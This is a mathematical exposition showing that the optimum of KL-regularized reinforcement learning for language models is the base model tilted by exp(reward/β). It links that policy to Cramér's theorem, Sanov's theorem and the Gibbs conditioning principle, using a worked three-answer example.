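# KL-regularized policies as base models conditioned on a high average reward

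## Base model, reward and the tilted policy

KL-regularized reinforcement learning adjusts a language model so that its answers earn more reward while the model stays close to its starting point. Developers use it to fit models to human preferences and to train them on problems whose solutions a program can check. The best policy under this method is very nearly the distribution of the original model's individual answers in the rare cases where many of its answers together reach a high average reward. Two results from large-deviation theory, the part of probability theory that deals with rare averages, explain why. Cramér's theorem gives the probability of such a high average, and the Gibbs conditioning principle gives the distribution of individual answers when it occurs. Both lead to the same formula, the original model reweighted by the exponential of the reward, which also follows from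 the training objective in a few lines.

### The training objective

For a fixed prompt, the *base model* p is the language model's distribution over answers before reward training, so p(y) is the probability of the answer y. Many papers call it the reference model or reference policy. An answer is a whole text, and p(y) is the product of its token probabilities, but the algebra below needs only the product. A *policy* q is any distribution over the same answers, including the one that training produces.

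The *reward* r(y) is the number that a reward function gives the answer y. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts, fitted a model to predict the choices, and used the model's output as the reward. In *GIST* (2026), a verifier gives a reward of 1 to a correct response and 0 to an incorrect one. Fan (2026) points out in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that the objective has the same form wherever the reward comes from.

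The *expected reward* of a policy q is its average reward over all answers y, E_q[r] = Σ q(y) r(y). Maximizing it alone gives a poor language model, because if one answer has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces that answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that it is a separate problem from bad exploration or a bad reward. Even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would still put all its probability on a single answer. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, every distribution over correct answers has the same expected reward, so maximizing it does not determine which of these distributions training should produce.

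The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the move:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)].

It is the expected log-ratio of q to p under q. With natural logarithms, as here, its unit is the nat. It is zero when q and p are the same distribution and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q ever produces an answer that p never does. A policy that always gives an answer to which the base model assigns probability 1/20 has moved log 20, or about 3.0 nats. The objective is then

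J(q) = E_q[r] − β KL(q||p),

where the *KL penalty* β > 0 is the price of one nat in units of reward.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for including the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the answers varied. It also keeps the policy where the learned reward is still valid. In their experiments on writing style, it helped define the task, because the labelers judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They subtracted β log [q(y)/p(y)] from the reward of each sampled answer, and the average of that modified reward is J(q).

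### The exact optimum

Put both terms of J under one sum and take out a factor of −β:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominators p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Write λ = 1/β for the *tilt strength*, let Z be the sum of p(y) exp(λr(y)) over all answers, and divide by it. The result is the *tilted policy*

q_λ(y) = p(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z.

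Substituting Z q_λ(y) for the denominator gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q||q_λ).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when q = q_λ. So the tilted policy is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is β log Z.

Fan derives the tilted policy with calculus instead, setting the derivative of the objective to zero with a Lagrange multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fan then uses strict concavity to show that the solution is the only maximizer. The rewriting above is simpler, and it also shows that any other policy q falls short of the maximum of J by exactly β KL(q||q_λ). Both *GIST* and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) state this gap (the latter writes β for what is 1/β here). A real network cannot represent every distribution over texts, but the identity still applies to those it can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement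 Learning* (2026) concludes that maximizing J within any restricted class of policies means finding the member with the smallest KL divergence to q_λ.

The derivation assumes that Z is finite. This holds if the set of answers is finite or the reward has an upper bound. Otherwise, Z can be infinite.

Two properties of the formula matter for reading the tilted policy as a version of the base model. Compare any two answers y and y′ that the base model can produce:

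q_λ(y)/q_λ(y′) = [p(y)/p(y′)] · exp(λ[r(y) − r(y′)]).

Tilting changes the odds between two answers based only on the difference in their rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Two answers with the same reward keep the odds they had under the base model. Tilting therefore changes only how much probability each reward level receives, and the distribution over answers within a level stays the same.

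Some researchers limit the KL divergence from p instead of penalizing it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, maximize the expected reward over all policies whose divergence from p is at most Δ. The solutions again have the form q_λ, with λ now set so that the divergence equals Δ.

Training only approximates this optimum. Nobody can list and reweight all possible answers, so training repeatedly samples answers from the policy, scores them and updates the policy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. Fan adds that many of the algorithms in use optimize surrogates of J. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target KL divergence. Each combination of base model, reward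 and β has only one optimum, so at least some of those runs either stopped short of it or had learned different rewards.

### The cumulant generating function

The normalizer Z depends on λ, and its logarithm contains most of what one wants to know about the tilted policies. Define

Λ(λ) = log E_p[exp(λr)],

where the expectation is under the base model. This is the *cumulant generating function* of the reward. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare also call it the log moment generating function, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, calls it the log-partition function. At λ = 0 it is zero, and the best attainable value of J is βΛ(1/β).

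Differentiate once:

Λ′(λ) = E_p[r exp(λr)] / E_p[exp(λr)] = Σ q_λ(y) r(y).

The first derivative is the mean reward under the tilted policy. A second differentiation, by the quotient rule, gives

Λ″(λ) = Σ q_λ(y) r(y)² − [Σ q_λ(y) r(y)]²,

which is the variance of the reward under the same policy.

A variance cannot be negative, so the mean reward never falls as λ grows. If the answers don't all have the same reward, the mean strictly rises, so no two values of λ give the same mean. Dymetman proves that, with finitely many answers, every mean strictly between the lowest and the highest reward corresponds to some λ, which is negative for means below the base model's own. We can therefore identify a tilted policy by its mean reward c instead of its tilt strength λ, and the large-deviation results are stated in terms of c.

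The distance from the base model comes out of the same function. Since log [q_λ(y)/p(y)] = λr(y) − Λ(λ), averaging under q_λ gives

KL(q_λ||p) = λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ).

### An example with three answers

Suppose the base model has three kinds of answer to a prompt, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Its mean reward is 0.25 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.35, and the variance is 0.3275. A slight tilt of λ = 0.1 raises the mean to 0.384. This increase of 0.034 is close to 0.1 times the variance, as expected from the second derivative.

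The tilt multiplies the probabilities of rewards 0, 1 and 2 by 1, e^λ and e^(2λ), then normalizes. The mean reward is exactly 1 when rewards 0 and 2 are equally likely, so 0.70 = 0.05 e^(2λ). This gives e^(2λ) = 14 and λ = ½ ln 14 ≈ 1.32, which corresponds to a KL penalty of β ≈ 0.758. The unnormalized weights are 0.700, 0.935 and 0.700, which sum to Z ≈ 2.335, so the tilted probabilities are about 0.300, 0.400 and 0.300. The best answer becomes six times as likely, and the probability of the worst falls from 0.70 to about 0.30. Since Λ(1.32) ≈ 0.848, the KL divergence from the base model is 1.320 − 0.848, or about 0.471 nats.

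Here is how some other policies do at the same β:

| Policy | Probabilities of rewards 0, 1, 2 | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.350 |
| Tilted policy | 0.300, 0.400, 0.300 | 1 | 0.471 | 0.643 |
| All three equally likely | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 | 0.481 | 0.636 |
| Always reward 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.386 | −0.051 |
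| Always reward 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2.996 | −0.270 |

Three of the policies have an expected reward of 1. Of these, the tilted policy diverges least from the base model, and the even split comes close. Always giving the best answer doubles the reward, but at this β the divergence penalty exceeds the reward. A different β would change the ranking. At β = 5 the optimal policy stays close to the base model, with a mean reward of 0.42, and at β = 0.2 it gives the best answer about 97% of the time.

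### Physics, control and language models

The exponential form is much older than language models. In statistical physics it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, in which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy. Reward corresponds to negative energy, and β corresponds to temperature.

Control theorists arrived at it while studying how to steer a random process. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* starts with a system that moves randomly between states when left alone, and lets a controller change the transition probabilities at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled ones. The optimal probability of moving to a state is then proportional to the uncontrolled probability times exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected total cost from that state onward. Todorov's later paper, *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), proves this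 by the argument used above, normalizing the expression until it becomes a KL divergence and setting that divergence to zero. It also gives a smaller example than the three answers, in which a controller may bias a fair coin when heads has a cost of 1 and tails has none. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. The controller could rule out heads altogether, but the KL cost would be too high.

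According to Dymetman, researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered these results. Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the tilted policy in 2019 and estimated its reward by sampling many texts from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β).

Korbak and colleagues also interpreted the formula as conditioning, but in a different sense from the large-deviations one. They treat the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence. Subtracting a constant from the rewards so that none is above zero leaves the tilted policy unchanged. With these shifted rewards, exp(λr(y)) lies between 0 and 1, so it can be treated as the probability that the answer y passes some test. By Bayes' rule, the base model conditioned on passing is exactly q_λ. In the three-answer example, using the original rewards, the test would pass every answer with reward 2, about 27% of those with reward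 1 and about 7% of those with reward 0. About one in six draws from the base model passes, and among the draws that pass, the three answers have probabilities 0.300, 0.400 and 0.300.

The reading is correct, but it defines the test so that the probability of passing is exponential in the reward, without giving an independent reason for that choice. In the large-deviation account, the event is a high average reward over many draws from the base model, and the exponential follows from conditioning on it.

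## How improbable a high average reward is: Cramér's theorem

Draw n answers to the same prompt from the base model, each independently of the others, and average their rewards. By the law of large numbers, this average settles near the base model's mean reward μ as n grows. In the three-answer example μ is 0.35, so 100 answers with an average reward of 1 are possible but would be extraordinary. Cramér's theorem gives the rate at which such an event becomes improbable. For any c above μ,

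(1/n) log P(average reward ≥ c) → −I(c) as n → ∞,

where

I(c) = the largest value of λc − Λ(λ) over all λ.

Here Λ is the cumulant generating function from the previous section, and I is the *rate function*. The probability falls as exp(−nI(c)) to leading exponential order, meaning that the true probability can differ from exp(−nI(c)) by a factor that grows or shrinks with n, as long as it does so more slowly than any exponential.

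The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér published the result in French in 1938, in a paper that Hugo Touchette translated as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018). Cramér worked on insurance and wanted to know how accurate the normal approximation was when a company's total claims were unusually large. The central limit theorem justifies that approximation for averages within a few multiples of 1/√n of the mean, but at a fixed distance from the mean the approximation can fail badly. In the three-answer example, a normal distribution with the right mean and variance puts the probability that 100 answers average at least 1 at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The true probability is about 2.4 × 10⁻²², roughly 70 million times larger.

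The theorem assumes that the rewards have light tails, meaning that E[exp(hr)] is finite for all h in some interval around zero. Cramér required this, and Wischik's *Cramér's Theorem* states the modern version under the same condition. Bounded rewards always satisfy it, including those from any verifier that returns 0 or 1. Unbounded rewards may not, and if Λ(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, the probability of a high average falls more slowly than any exponential.

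### Reading the rate function from Λ

The *Legendre transform* turns Λ into I, and it is easiest to see on a graph of Λ(λ) against λ. The curve passes through the origin with slope μ and bends upward, because its second derivative is a variance. A straight line through the origin with slope c starts out above the curve as λ increases from zero, because c is greater than μ. The height of the line above the curve at λ is λc − Λ(λ), so I(c) is the largest vertical gap between them.

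The gap is widest where Λ′(λ) = c, because the curve and the line have the same slope there. At this tilt strength, the tilted policy has mean reward c, and the gap equals λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ), which is also the tilted policy's KL divergence from the base model. You can also find I(c) by sliding the line down until it just touches the curve. The line then crosses the vertical axis at −I(c). TU Berlin's *Large Deviations and Cramer's Theorem* illustrates this with an interactive plot.

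In the three-answer example, the tilted policy with mean reward 1 has a KL divergence of about 0.471 nats from the base model, so I(1) ≈ 0.471. Each additional draw multiplies exp(−nI(1)) by about 0.624.

MIT's *Large deviations Theory. Cramér's Theorem* (2013) shows that I is convex, never negative, zero at μ, and increasing above μ. At c = 2, the highest reward in the example, the gap widens as λ grows and approaches −log 0.05 ≈ 2.996 without reaching it. This limit matches the exact probability, 0.05ⁿ, because n draws average 2 only if every draw has reward 2. For c above 2, the gap grows without limit, so I(c) is infinite and the event is impossible.

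### The upper bound

Half of the proof takes only a few lines. Let S be the sum of the n rewards, so the event is S ≥ nc, and take any λ ≥ 0.

1. If S ≥ nc, then exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnc).
2. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity X reaches a level a > 0 by E[X]/a. Applied to X = exp(λS) and a = exp(λnc), it gives P(S ≥ nc) ≤ E[exp(λS)] exp(−λnc).
3. The draws are independent, so the expectation of exp(λS) is the product of n equal factors E_p[exp(λr)]. That product is exp(nΛ(λ)).
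4. Together, P(S ≥ nc) ≤ exp(−n[λc − Λ(λ)]).

The last line holds for every λ ≥ 0, so we can choose the λ that gives the smallest bound. In the example, λ = 1 gives a bound of 0.643ⁿ, λ = 2 gives 0.714ⁿ, and the best choice, λ ≈ 1.32, gives 0.624ⁿ. Negative values of λ would not help, because λc − Λ(λ) is negative when λ < 0 and c > μ. MIT shows this using Jensen's inequality, which implies Λ(λ) ≥ λμ. The best bound is therefore exp(−nI(c)).

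This half is stronger than the theorem requires, since the inequality, usually called the Chernoff bound, holds for every n and not only in the limit. The exponential of the reward appears here because it turns a sum over draws into a product, and independence then lets us handle each factor separately.

### The lower bound: making the rare event typical

We still have to show that the probability is not much smaller than the bound. This step is the first to use tilting as a tool for computing probabilities. Cramér credits a similar transformation to the actuary Fredrik Esscher, who used it in 1932 to study insurance risk.

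The idea is to compute the probability under a different distribution, one in which an average of c is ordinary, and then correct for the change. From the definition of the tilted policy, p(y) = q_λ(y) exp(−λr(y) + Λ(λ)). Multiply this over n answers:

p(y₁)···p(yₙ) = q_λ(y₁)···q_λ(yₙ) · exp(−λS + nΛ(λ)).

The correction factor depends on the answers only through their total reward S. We choose λ so that the tilted policy has mean reward c. Pham (2008), in *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance*, then completes the proof as follows.

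Pick a small ε > 0 and count only those batches whose average lies between c and c + ε. Leaving out the others can only lower the probability. In the batches that remain, S is less than n(c + ε), so the correction factor is greater than exp(−n[λc − Λ(λ)] − nλε), which is exp(−nI(c) − nλε). Therefore

P(S ≥ nc) ≥ exp(−nI(c) − nλε) · Q(c ≤ S/n < c + ε),

where Q is the probability when all n answers come from q_λ. Under Q the average has mean c, so by the central limit theorem it falls just above c about half the time, and the last factor tends to 1/2. Take logarithms and divide by n. The contribution of the 1/2 vanishes as n grows, leaving −I(c) − λε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the limit is at least −I(c), which matches the upper bound.

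Two cases need separate treatment. If c is the highest possible reward, no finite λ gives the tilted policy a mean of c, but the probability that n draws average c is exactly the nth power of the base model's probability of that reward. If the rewards are unbounded, Pham first considers only draws with rewards between −M and M, then lets M grow.

Other proofs avoid the explicit change of distribution. *A short proof of Cramér's theorem in R* (2010) uses convex duality. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, uses KL divergences throughout and obtains the rate directly as the smallest divergence from p among distributions with mean reward at least c. The tilting proof has the advantage of constructing a distribution under which the rare event is typical, and it gives a practical way to simulate that event.

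Sampling from the base model, one would need around 4 × 10²¹ batches of 100 answers to see one batch average at least 1. About half of the batches drawn from the tilted policy reach that average. Averaging their correction factors, with zero for the batches that miss, gives an unbiased estimate of the probability under the base model. This is importance sampling, and Pham shows that the λ used in the proof is the best exponential tilt for it, in the sense that the estimator's second moment falls at the fastest possible exponential rate. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) shows that with a weaker tilt θ, the estimate is almost certainly zero unless the number of batches grows at least about as fast as exp(n[I(c) − θc + Λ(θ)]). For 100 answers in the example, that expression is about 21 with the roughly correct tilt θ = 1 and about 3 ×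 10²⁰ with no tilt.

### Closed forms

For some reward distributions the maximization has an explicit solution. Pham gives several, including these:

| Reward under the base model | Reward under the tilted policy | I(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² | Gaussian with mean μ + λσ² and variance σ² | (c − μ)²/(2σ²) |
| Pass/fail: 1 with probability a, otherwise 0 | 1 with probability ae^λ/(1 − a + ae^λ), otherwise 0 | c log(c/a) + (1 − c) log[(1 − c)/(1 − a)] |
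| Exponential with mean m | Exponential with mean m/(1 − λm), for λ < 1/m | c/m − 1 − log(c/m) |

In the Gaussian case, Λ(λ) = μλ + σ²λ²/2. Setting its derivative equal to c gives λ = (c − μ)/σ², and substituting this value gives the formula in the table. Tilting a Gaussian reward shifts its mean without changing its variance. The rate is half a nat per draw for an average one standard deviation above the mean, and 2 nats per draw for an average two standard deviations above it.

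The Gaussian formula with the measured mean and variance approximates the rate of a non-Gaussian reward well when c is near μ, but it can be far off elsewhere. In the three-answer example at c = 1, it gives 0.65²/(2 × 0.3275) ≈ 0.645 nats, while the correct rate is 0.471, because this reward has a longer tail on the high side than a Gaussian of the same variance. The error in the rate is multiplied by n, which is why the normal approximation was wrong by a factor of 70 million.

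The pass/fail formula is the *binary relative entropy*, the KL divergence between a coin with heads probability c and one with heads probability a. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, so a = 0.1. The rate at c = 0.5 is 0.5 log 5 + 0.5 log(5/9) ≈ 0.511 nats per attempt. The probability that at least half of n attempts succeed is therefore at most 0.6ⁿ, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for 20 attempts. The corresponding tilt strength is log 9 ≈ 2.20, which raises the odds of success from 1:9 to 1:1.

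The exponential case shows that the light-tail condition is weak. The theorem applies even though an exponential reward has no upper limit and Λ(λ) is infinite once λ reaches 1/m. But when the penalty β is m or less, Z is infinite and the training objective has no optimal policy.

### Exact probabilities and the prefactor

The example is small enough to compute exact probabilities and compare them with the theorem. Two draws average exactly 1 if both have reward 1, or if one has reward 0 and the other reward 2. The probability is 0.25² + 2 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.1325. The same calculation for four draws gives 0.0375. The exponential term exp(−0.471n) is far larger, at 0.390 for two draws and 0.152 for four.

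| n | Average exactly 1 | Average at least 1 | exp(−nI(1)) | Estimate of "exactly 1" with prefactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1325 | 0.1600 | 0.390 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 0.0375 | 0.0473 | 0.152 | 0.0391 |
| 10 | 0.00144 | 0.00188 | 0.00897 | 0.00146 |
| 100 | 1.74 × 10⁻²² | 2.37 × 10⁻²² | 3.39 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.75 × 10⁻²² |

The gap has a simple explanation in terms of the tilted policy. When the total reward is exactly n, the correction factor in the lower-bound proof is the same for every batch, namely exp(−nI(1)). So there is an exact identity:

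P(average = 1) = exp(−nI(1)) · Q(average = 1).

For n = 2 this gives 0.1325 = 0.3896 × 0.3401. Under the tilted policy, averages near 1 are typical, and exactly 1 is only one of several such averages. The total reward has standard deviation √(nσ²), where σ² = Λ″(λ) ≈ 0.599 is the variance of a single reward under the tilted policy. As n grows, the probability spreads over a number of totals proportional to √n, and the middle one has probability about 1/√(2πnσ²). Multiplying exp(−nI(1)) by this factor gives the last column of the table. This approximation is 7% too high at n = 2 and less than 2% too high at n = 10. *Large Deviations for the d'Arcais Numbers* (2026) states this local version of the result for integer-valued variables.

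The probability of an average of at least 1 also includes the totals above n. Each extra point of reward multiplies the correction factor by e^(−λ) ≈ 0.267, so the higher totals contribute a nearly geometric series. In the limit, they raise the probability by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.267), or about 1.36. The ratio in the table is already 1.36 at n = 100.

Bahadur and Rao (1960), in *On deviations of the sample mean*, proved the general result. Györfi, Harremoës and Tusnády (2012), in *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities*, give it in two forms. If the rewards do not all lie on an evenly spaced grid, as with the scores of a typical learned reward model, then

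P(average ≥ c) ≈ exp(−nI(c)) / [λ√(2πnσ²)],

with λ and σ² again those of the tilted policy with mean c. If the rewards do lie on a grid with spacing d, then (1 − e^(−λd))/d replaces λ, and c must be an average that n draws can actually produce. For the model that solves 10% of its attempts, the grid version puts the probability of at least 10 successes in 20 at 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. The exact binomial value is 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, about a fifth of the exponential bound.

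Cramér had already obtained the factor of 1/√n in 1938, along with a series of smaller corrections, but only for variables whose distribution has a continuous part. That excludes pass/fail rewards and the three-answer example. According to *Probabilities of very large deviations*, Bahadur and Rao extended the result to random variables of all types.

Cramér's theorem gives only the limit of (1/n) log P, so it omits the prefactor of 1/√n, which contributes −(log n)/(2n) and tends to zero. The convergence is slow. For an average of at least 1, the rate per draw, −(1/n) log P, is 0.916 at n = 2, 0.627 at n = 10 and 0.498 at n = 100, compared with a limit of 0.471. At n = 100 the rate is within 6% of its limit, but exp(−nI(1)) still overstates the probability 14-fold. An estimate of the probability of a particular batch should therefore include the prefactor.

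The exponent is still enough to compare two rare events when n is large. In the example, I(1.1) ≈ 0.612, about 0.140 nats more than I(1), so the probability of an average of at least 1.1 falls faster as n grows than the probability of an average of at least 1. Of the batches of 100 answers that average at least 1, fewer than one in a million average at least 1.1. A large batch that reaches a high threshold c therefore almost always has an average close to c.

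## What each answer looks like when the average is high: the Gibbs conditioning principle

Suppose we draw many batches of n independent answers from the base model and keep only those whose average reward is at least c, where c is above the base model's mean reward μ and below the highest possible reward. As n grows with c fixed, the distribution of a single answer from a kept batch, say the first, tends to the tilted policy q_λ with mean reward c. This is the *Gibbs conditioning principle*. Yu proves a strong form of this convergence, in which the KL divergence of the answer's distribution from q_λ tends to zero.

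We could equally use the second answer or the last, because the answer at every position in a batch has the same distribution. This requires choosing the position without looking at the rewards.

In the three-answer example, two draws have an average reward of exactly 1 with probability 0.1325. The first answer has reward 0 and the second has reward 2 with probability 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035, so given an average of 1, the chance that the first answer has reward 0 is 0.035/0.1325, or 0.264. A single answer has reward 0 with probability 0.70 under the base model and 0.300 under the tilted policy.

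| n | Chance of reward 0, average exactly 1 | Chance of reward 0, average at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.273 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 0.289 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.299 | 0.297 |
| Limit | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Both columns approach the limit from below. When the average is exactly 1, the other answers in the batch have to offset any answer with reward 0, which is harder when the batch is small. When the average only has to be at least 1, the mean reward of a kept answer is also slightly above 1 (1.09 at n = 2 and 1.03 at n = 10), which makes zeros less likely.

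The enormous number of texts a language model can produce does not slow the convergence, because whether a batch reaches the threshold depends on its first answer only through that answer's reward. Two texts with the same reward therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as under the base model, at every n, and only the probabilities of the reward levels have to converge.

### Sanov's theorem

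The standard proof starts with whole batches and then moves to single answers. The *empirical distribution* of a batch, or its histogram, is the fraction of draws that gave each answer. The batch's average reward is the mean reward under this histogram, so the average is at least c exactly when the histogram lies in Γ, the set of distributions with mean reward at least c.

Suppose there are finitely many kinds of answer, and the answer y occurs n_y times in the batch. Then

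P(histogram) = [n! / Π n_y!] · Π p(y)^(n_y).

The first factor counts the orders in which these answers can occur, and the second is the probability of any one order. If ν is the histogram, with ν(y) = n_y/n, Stirling's approximation for the factorials turns the expression into exp(−n KL(ν||p)), apart from a factor that varies only polynomially with n. Balsubramani (2024), in *Entropy, concentration, and learning*, traces this calculation to Ludwig Boltzmann, who used it in 1877 to study gas molecules.

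Many histograms may lie in Γ, but with m kinds of answer there are at most (n + 1)^m histograms altogether. Adding up polynomially many terms does not change an exponential rate, so the largest term determines it:

(1/n) log P(histogram in Γ) → −(smallest KL(q||p) for q in Γ).

This is *Sanov's theorem*, from 1957. It also holds for sets other than Γ, and for infinitely many possible answers, as long as the smallest divergence is the same with or without the set's boundary. Γ is convex, since a mixture of two distributions with mean reward at least c has mean reward at least c. For convex sets, Yu shows, following Imre Csiszár, that the probability is at most exp(−n · smallest KL) for every n, with no polynomial factor.

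### The I-projection

The distribution in Γ with the smallest KL divergence from p is the *I-projection* of p onto Γ. It is the tilted policy with mean c, and the proof takes two lines. For any distribution R over answers, insert q_λ into the log-ratio:

KL(R||p) = KL(R||q_λ) + E_R[log (q_λ/p)].

The logarithm on the right is λr − Λ(λ), and I(c) = λc − Λ(λ). Therefore

KL(R||p) = KL(R||q_λ) + I(c) + λ(E_R[r] − c).

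For c above μ, λ is positive, so the last term cannot be negative when R is in Γ. This gives the *Pythagorean inequality*

KL(R||p) ≥ KL(R||q_λ) + KL(q_λ||p).

Any R in Γ other than q_λ is strictly farther from p than q_λ is. If R has mean exactly c, the inequality becomes an equality, and KL divergence behaves like squared distance in a right triangle with the right angle at q_λ. In the three-answer example, the divergence from the even split to the base model is 0.481 nats, which is the sum of 0.010 nats from the even split to the tilted policy and 0.471 nats from the tilted policy to the base model.

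Csiszár proved that the same inequality holds for the I-projection onto any convex set. Convexity also ensures there is only one I-projection. Grendar studies sets with several I-projections in *Gibbs Conditioning Extended, Boltzmann Conditioning Introduced*. For these sets, the kept batches divide among the I-projections.

### The most likely way to reach a high average

Nearly all kept batches have histograms close to q_λ. If a kept batch's histogram lies at least δ nats from q_λ, the Pythagorean inequality implies that it lies at least I(c) + δ nats from p. By Sanov's theorem, such batches have total probability at most about exp(−n[I(c) + δ]), while the probability of keeping a batch at all is about exp(−nI(c)). Such batches therefore make up at most roughly exp(−nδ) of the kept ones, and this share vanishes as n grows, for any δ > 0. An answer drawn at random from a kept batch is a sample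 from that batch's histogram, which is almost always close to q_λ, so the answer's distribution tends to q_λ.

One often hears this summarized as a rare event happening in the most likely way. The phrase refers to the histogram, and it is false for individual batches. Here are all the ways in which ten answers can average exactly 1 in the example:

| Answers with reward 0, 1, 2 | Number of orders | Probability of each order | Share of kept batches |
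|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 0 | 1 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.07% |
| 1, 8, 1 | 90 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3% |
| 2, 6, 2 | 1,260 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 26.2% |
| 3, 4, 3 | 4,200 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 48.9% |
| 4, 2, 4 | 3,150 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 20.5% |
| 5, 0, 5 | 252 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.9% |

The most likely single batch has ten answers with reward 1. It is almost six times as likely as any particular batch with three zeros, four ones and three twos. But there are 4,200 such mixed batches, and together they account for nearly half of the total. Their histogram is 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, which matches the tilted policy to one decimal place. Balsubramani uses terms from physics, in which an ordered batch is a microstate and its histogram is a macrostate. The principle concerns the most likely macrostate. The KL divergence measures the balance between the number of orders and the probability of each.

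The match with q_λ is usually less exact. For example, four answers cannot have a histogram of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, and Grendar notes that the most probable histogram and the I-projection generally differ when n is finite.

### A proof without counting

Yu's version of Csiszár's argument does not use histograms and gives a bound for every n. We write ω for the distribution of one answer in a kept batch.

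1. Conditioning on an event restricts the base model's distribution over batches to that event and divides it by P(event). The KL divergence of the kept batch from n independent base-model draws is therefore exactly −log P(event).
2. When the reference draws are independent, the KL divergence of a whole batch is at least the sum of the divergences of its single draws. So −log P(event) ≥ n KL(ω||p).
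3. Every kept batch has an average of at least c, so ω has mean reward at least c, and the Pythagorean inequality gives KL(ω||p) ≥ KL(ω||q_λ) + I(c).
4. Putting these together, KL(ω||q_λ) ≤ −(1/n) log P(event) − I(c).

By Cramér's theorem, the right-hand side tends to zero, which completes the proof. The bound is loose. For ten answers with an average reward of at least 1, the bound is 0.156 nats, while the actual divergence is about 0.0015 nats.

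### The error for a whole batch

The looseness comes from step 2, which discards the dependence between the answers in a batch. We can measure this dependence when the average is exactly c. The correction factor between base-model draws and tilted draws is exp(−nI(c)) for every batch with total reward nc, so base-model batches and tilted batches have the same distribution once we condition both on this total.

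So we can treat a kept batch as n independent tilted draws that happened to average c. By step 1, now applied to the tilted draws, its KL divergence from n unconditioned tilted draws is −log Q(event), where Q is the probability under tilting. Since P(event) = exp(−nI(c)) · Q(event),

KL(kept batch || n tilted draws) = −log P(event) − nI(c).

Balsubramani (2020), in *Sharp finite-sample concentration of independent variables*, gives a short proof of this identity for any number of fixed averages. For whole-number rewards, the earlier estimate of 1/√(2πnσ²) for Q(event) makes the divergence about ½ log(2πnσ²). In the example:

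| n | KL for the whole batch (nats) | KL per draw (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.078 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 1.398 | 0.349 |
| 10 | 1.831 | 0.183 |
| 100 | 2.967 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 4.117 | 0.004 |

The error for the whole batch grows like ½ log n, so the error per draw tends to zero. Balsubramani (2024) states that the whole-batch divergence tends to zero, but the identity shows this only when the divergence is divided by n.

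*Information from coincidences* (2026) splits the whole-batch divergence into a term for the dependence between draws and n times the divergence of a single draw. For ten answers averaging exactly 1, the dependence accounts for 1.822 of the 1.831 nats, and the ten single-draw divergences add up to only 0.009. Each answer on its own therefore almost exactly follows the tilted distribution. The batch differs from independent tilted draws in that its total does not fluctuate.

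If the average only has to be at least c, one more term appears:

KL(kept batch || n tilted draws) = −log P(event) − nI(c) − λ(expected total − nc).

The expected overshoot in the total reward stays bounded as n grows, so the divergence still grows like ½ log n. It is about 2.2 nats for 100 answers with an average reward of at least 1.

### How many answers behave independently

As n grows, the joint distribution of any fixed number k of answers from a kept batch tends to that of k independent draws from q_λ. To let k grow with n, we can cut the batch into n/k blocks and apply the inequality of step 2 to them. Each block's divergence from k independent draws from q_λ is at most k/n times the whole batch's divergence, so at most about k log n/(2n). The k answers are therefore close to independent draws from q_λ if k is small compared with n/log n.

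The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman found how large the error actually is. *A Maxwell principle for generalized Orlicz balls* (2020) restates their theorem for variables with a probability density. The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. When k is large but a small share of n, the error is about 0.24k/n. For 100 answers out of 10,000, it is about 0.0024, whereas the bound from the previous paragraph allows an error of 0.16.

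If k is a fixed share of n, the error does not vanish. For half the batch, it tends to about 0.17. The total reward of one half has half the variance it would have under independent draws, because a higher total in one half means a lower total in the other.

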